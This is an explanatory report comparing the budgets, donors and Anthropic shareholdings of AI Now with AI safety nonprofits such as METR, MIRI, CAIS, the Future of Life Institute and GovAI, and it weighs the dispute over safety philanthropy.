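AI Now is much smaller than the best-known nonprofits that work on severe or catastrophic risks from AI. It probably spent between $1.2 million and $1.6 million in 2024, when three of those groups spent $6.5 million, $8.2 million and $17.4 million. Safety-focused groups also rely more on a few people who made fortunes in technology, while AI Now's two largest funders are old foundations with many other interests. Both AI Now and safety-focused groups have donors that have bought shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

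The comparison covers five groups:

- The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does research, field-building and advocacy to reduce existential risks from AI.
- The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI policy and makes grants to other organisations.
- METR tests what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies and publicises the dangers of AI that is smarter than people.
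- The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) researches AI policy and has a US and a UK body.

### Revenue and spending

The 2024 figures for METR and the Future of Life Institute come from their tax returns, as reproduced in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* and *Future Of Life Institute*. MIRI's 2024 figures come from its own copy of its Form 990, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025). The 2025 figures come from two audits, the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* and MIRI's *Financial Statements*.

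| Group | 2024 revenue | 2024 spending | 2025 revenue | 2025 spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | $21.3 million | $17.4 million | $45.4 million | $46.2 million |
| METR | $13.6 million | $8.2 million | – | – |
| GovAI (US body) | $5.75 million (unconfirmed) | $920,000 (unconfirmed) | – | – |
| CAIS | At least $2.3 million | – | – | – |
| MIRI | $1.5 million | $6.5 million | $4.6 million | $7.7 million |
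| AI Now | At least $785,000 | $1.2–1.6 million (estimate) | At least $667,500 | – |

The revenue figure for CAIS comes from Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. Like AI Now's, it counts only traced grants, so it is a minimum. CAIS's own tax return would give a fuller total.

Spending is a better guide to a group's size than one year's revenue. MIRI received $596,000 in donations and grants in 2024, less than AI Now's identified grants, but spent $6.5 million by drawing on earlier gifts. At the end of that year, MIRI held $6.1 million that donors had set aside for later use, which accountants had already counted as income. Its investments also earned $1.8 million in 2025, more than two and a half times AI Now's identified grants for that year.

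The Future of Life Institute's revenue has swung even more widely. ProPublica lists it as $549.5 million in 2021, minus $85.6 million in 2022 and $4.7 million in 2023. Revenue can be negative because it includes losses on the sale of investments. The institute spent $379 million in 2022 and between $16 million and $17.5 million in each of 2021, 2023 and 2024.

GovAI's US body reportedly took in $5.75 million in 2024 and spent $920,000, but those figures still need checking against its return. Even if they are right, GovAI probably didn't save most of its money. GovAI (2026) describes the UK body as a subsidiary of the US one in its privacy policy. A US return normally covers only the corporation that files it, so salaries paid in Britain would appear in the UK body's accounts. The US body may also have counted grants for several years' work as income in 2024.

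METR's revenue for 2024 may include a balance transferred from the Alignment Research Center, the charity it was previously part of. Its surplus for the year equaled its net assets at the end of the year, $5,404,631, so the corporation started the year with no net assets. AI Now's first return may include a similar transfer.

Total spending can also be misleading when a group gives much of its money away. According to its *Audited Financial Statements*, the Future of Life Institute made $7.3 million in grants in 2024 and $26.7 million in 2025. Excluding grants, it spent about $10.1 million in 2024 and $19.5 million in 2025. Even the lower figure is at least six times AI Now's estimated budget for 2024.

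The gap has more to do with the number of staff than with pay. In 2024, AI Now paid its two directors amounts within the range that METR paid its senior staff. The Future of Life Institute's executive director received $474,839. MIRI employed 28 people during 2024, while AI Now listed only seven with staff titles in late 2025.

### A few large donors

| Group | Largest known funder | Share |
|---|---|---|
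| Future of Life Institute | Lightcone Foundation | 99% of 2025 revenue |
| CAIS | Good Ventures | 71% of traced grants, 2023–24 |
| MIRI | Dustin Moskovitz | 61% of gifts announced for December 2025 to early 2026 |
| AI Now | MacArthur Foundation | 42% of identified grants since 2022 |

The shares cover different periods, so they give only a rough ranking. METR and GovAI are missing because there is no reliable total for calculating their shares.

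Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are probably the largest donors to AI safety. They give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders*, a machine-written wiki, estimates that Coefficient Giving has directed about $336 million to AI safety since 2014, including roughly $50 million in 2024. The wiki is a weak source, but individual grants confirm that the sums are large.

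Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* records a November 2022 recommendation of $5.16 million in general support for CAIS, and Grantable lists the same amount as a payment from Good Ventures in 2023. Good Ventures paid another $4 million that year. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant* describes a final award of $1.87 million as enough for about a year of operations. Grantable doesn't list a payment of that size, so its total for CAIS is probably too low.

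After Good Ventures, the largest source on Grantable's list for CAIS is the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, with $1.05 million in 2024. Community foundations pass on money from private donors, whose names don't appear in the return. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety* separately lists $1 million in 2024 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. This could be part of the same money, so adding the two might count it twice.

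Coefficient Giving has also been an important funder of GovAI. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists two grants in November 2024 worth $1 million and two in February 2025 worth $3.4 million. Moskovitz's latest gift to MIRI seems to have come from him personally. MIRI thanks him by name for $10 million, and an anonymous donor for $2.9 million, in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Moskovitz's gift alone is almost twice all the funding that can be traced to AI Now since 2022.

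Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds rather than holding a large endowment. A panel estimates how useful each additional dollar would be to each applicant, and Tallinn decides how far to trust each panel member and can adjust the final amounts. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.3 million in recommended grants, all to be paid by Tallinn. MIRI's share was $1.6 million, GovAI's $756,000, METR's $548,000 and CAIS's $289,000, with $772,000 more for CAIS's sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund. Most of the money for MIRI, GovAI and METR depended on their raising matching donations elsewhere.

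The panel included MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares, who both sat on the fund's main track. That track recommended only $46,000 for MIRI, and a separate track, concerned with freedom, recommended nearly all the rest. The apparent conflict of interest therefore applies to only a small part of the money recommended for MIRI.

A third track dealt with fairness, which is closer to AI Now's interests. The round's grants included $170,000 to a responsible AI lab at Cornell University, and a total of $3.6 million to applicants who had flagged their work as relevant to fairness but not freedom. Safety donors do fund some work on the harms that AI Now studies, though AI Now is not among the listed recipients.

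The Future of Life Institute's largest donor in 2025 was the Lightcone Foundation, which gave $45.2 million and has the institute's executive director on its board. The money probably came originally from Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave the institute $665.8 million in 2021 according to Longterm Wiki. The institute's return for that year is consistent with this, showing $670.5 million in contributions. The institute spent $379 million in 2022 and may have moved much of that to related organisations such as Lightcone. The list of grants in its 2022 return would show whether it did.

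METR has the most varied support of the five. Its first large funding came through the Audacious Project, a collaborative funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) says the money would pay for tests of whether AI systems can act as autonomous agents. METR now also lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, Britain's AI Security Institute and a contract with the European AI Office. It does not list Coefficient Giving.

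### Older foundations, and one funder in common

Ford and MacArthur, which together account for 62% of AI Now's identified grants, fund AI as one programme among several and were giving to other causes long before anyone worried about AI. Most funding for safety-focused groups comes from living donors who can decide quickly and give very large sums. AI Now's grants before 2026 were much smaller. Its 2023 and 2024 grants from the Omidyar Network were both below the $205,000 average that Omidyar Network's *Who We Are* gives for those two years.

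The contrast is not complete, since Omidyar's money also came from technology and some older foundations also fund safety work. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation funds METR and is a founding member of Humanity AI, the coalition whose pooled fund supports AI Now. Packard is the only clear overlap between AI Now's funders and those of the safety groups, though its link to AI Now is indirect and depends on it having paid into the pool.

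### Money from AI companies and shares in them

AI Now has refused company donations since 2022 at the latest. CAIS has been less strict, and in 2024 it received $333,333 from OpenAI's nonprofit, about 14% of the grants that Grantable traced for that year. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, a restriction that isn't in AI Now's published policy. But the companies give METR "significant free tokens", or free use of the models it tests. This is a useful gift, even if METR could hardly do its work without access to the models.

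A charity that refuses company donations can still depend partly on the profits of an industry it criticises, because foundations and rich donors invest. A foundation that owns shares in an AI company has more to give away when those shares rise, and it also has a reason to want the company to do well.

Two of AI Now's funders, Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation, bought shares in Anthropic alongside the Nathan Cummings Foundation, which is not a known funder of AI Now. Omidyar announced the purchase in April 2024 (Omidyar Network, 2024). The seller was the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a large donor to AI safety. The announcement mentions just under 50,000 shares, but it is unclear whether that was the whole purchase or Omidyar's part of it. ImpactAlpha puts the three foundations' combined investment at $7.5 million. None of AI Now's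 other funders is named as a buyer.

In ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat at the AI table*, Omidyar's chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, describes calling a contact at Anthropic to offer an investor who cared about the company's mission as well as returns. Omidyar says it hopes such investors will protect Anthropic's commitment to safety, so it wanted influence over the company. The Daily Wire's *Liberal Foundation Called Out By JD Vance Has Stake In AI Company* treats that influence as the problem, and suggests that Ford's stake supports the Trump administration's suspicion that Anthropic limited police use of its models for political reasons.

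The main safety donors invested in Anthropic earlier. When the company announced its first funding round, worth $124 million, in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor. Moskovitz also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whose philanthropy Schmidt Sciences funds METR. So did the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit since renamed. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes it as a funder of AI safety that also makes for-profit investments in its areas of interest. It isn't clear how much of their stakes these investors still hold, but they had much more reason than Ford or Omidyar to care about Anthropic's value.

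Owning shares in a company does not appear to give a funder control over its grantees. Omidyar Network says that grantees have "complete control" over their programmes and independence in their public statements. That is the funder's own description, and a charity that wants its grant renewed may still be careful about what it says, but the grantees' behaviour supports it. AI Now has publicly criticised Anthropic since Ford and Omidyar bought their shares. MIRI takes money from both Tallinn and Moskovitz and wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, which would presumably cause a sharp fall in Anthropic's share price.

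The three foundations' $7.5 million is less than 0.4% of the $1.94 billion that Omidyar alone says it has committed since 2004. The shares have presumably risen a lot since 2024, but it is hard to believe that either foundation would try to protect them by pressuring a small policy institute.

### The dispute over safety philanthropy

Critics of safety philanthropy say that a few technology billionaires have used their money to steer policy towards speculative future risks and away from harms that people already suffer. AI Now makes a version of this argument when it claims that talk of existential risk has helped the industry. In October 2023 the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon applied the criticism to government in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reporting that Open Philanthropy was funding an organisation that paid the salaries of AI fellows in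 congressional offices and federal agencies.

This resembles the Daily Wire's accusation about Omidyar and the Federal Trade Commission, since in both stories money from a technology fortune supports experts who then advise the government. Bordelon's evidence is better, because the fellowships paid people while they worked in government, whereas nobody has shown that Omidyar had any part in the commission's appointments. But placing a fellow in an office doesn't necessarily change the law, because the fellow's employer could ignore the advice.

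Safety groups' budgets let them spend more on publicity than AI Now can. The Future of Life Institute spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications in 2025, more than three times AI Now's whole estimated budget for 2024. MIRI's outreach spending more than doubled in 2025, to $3.8 million, while its research spending fell by almost half.

The idea that this money serves the AI companies is less convincing. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Tallinn's priorities include efforts to restrict AI. MIRI's 2024 publications include work on verifying international agreements about AI development, which few companies would choose to pay for.

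Safety philanthropy can be defended on the grounds that other donors had neglected these risks. Coefficient Giving chooses causes partly by how little money they already receive, and the Omidyar Network has openly put immediate risks ahead of existential ones. Humanity AI has similar priorities. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence*, its members must make grants in at least one of its five areas, none of which is mainly about catastrophic risk. Without Moskovitz and Tallinn, it is hard to see who would have funded work on that risk on the same scale.

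Safety groups also dispute the word "speculative". METR argues that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, and that events might move too fast for anyone to respond once the danger was obvious. Its website once listed finding new cybersecurity exploits among the things AI would probably be able to do one day, but METR removed that example because AI can now do it. "Speculative" fits these risks less well than it did in 2023, though this doesn't prove that a catastrophe is likely.

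AI Now's funders also argue that they support neglected work. Omidyar Network says that it works only where it sees "systemic gaps in funding". Almeida (2026), in *Ten Foundations Pledge $500M to Shape AI Around People, Not Profit*, sums up Humanity AI's case as the belief that civil society, as well as Silicon Valley, should decide how AI changes American life. On this view, efforts to give the public influence over AI are underfunded, and grants to groups like AI Now help correct that.

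That argument was stronger when the foundations were spending less. Humanity AI plans to spend about $100 million a year, while Coefficient Giving's estimated AI safety spending in 2024 and Tallinn's 2025 round together total roughly $84 million. The totals are not quite comparable, because Humanity AI's figure is a plan that also covers education and the arts, and the safety total leaves out Buterin's money and many smaller donors. But they suggest that AI Now's small budget is a poor guide to how much money is available for its causes.
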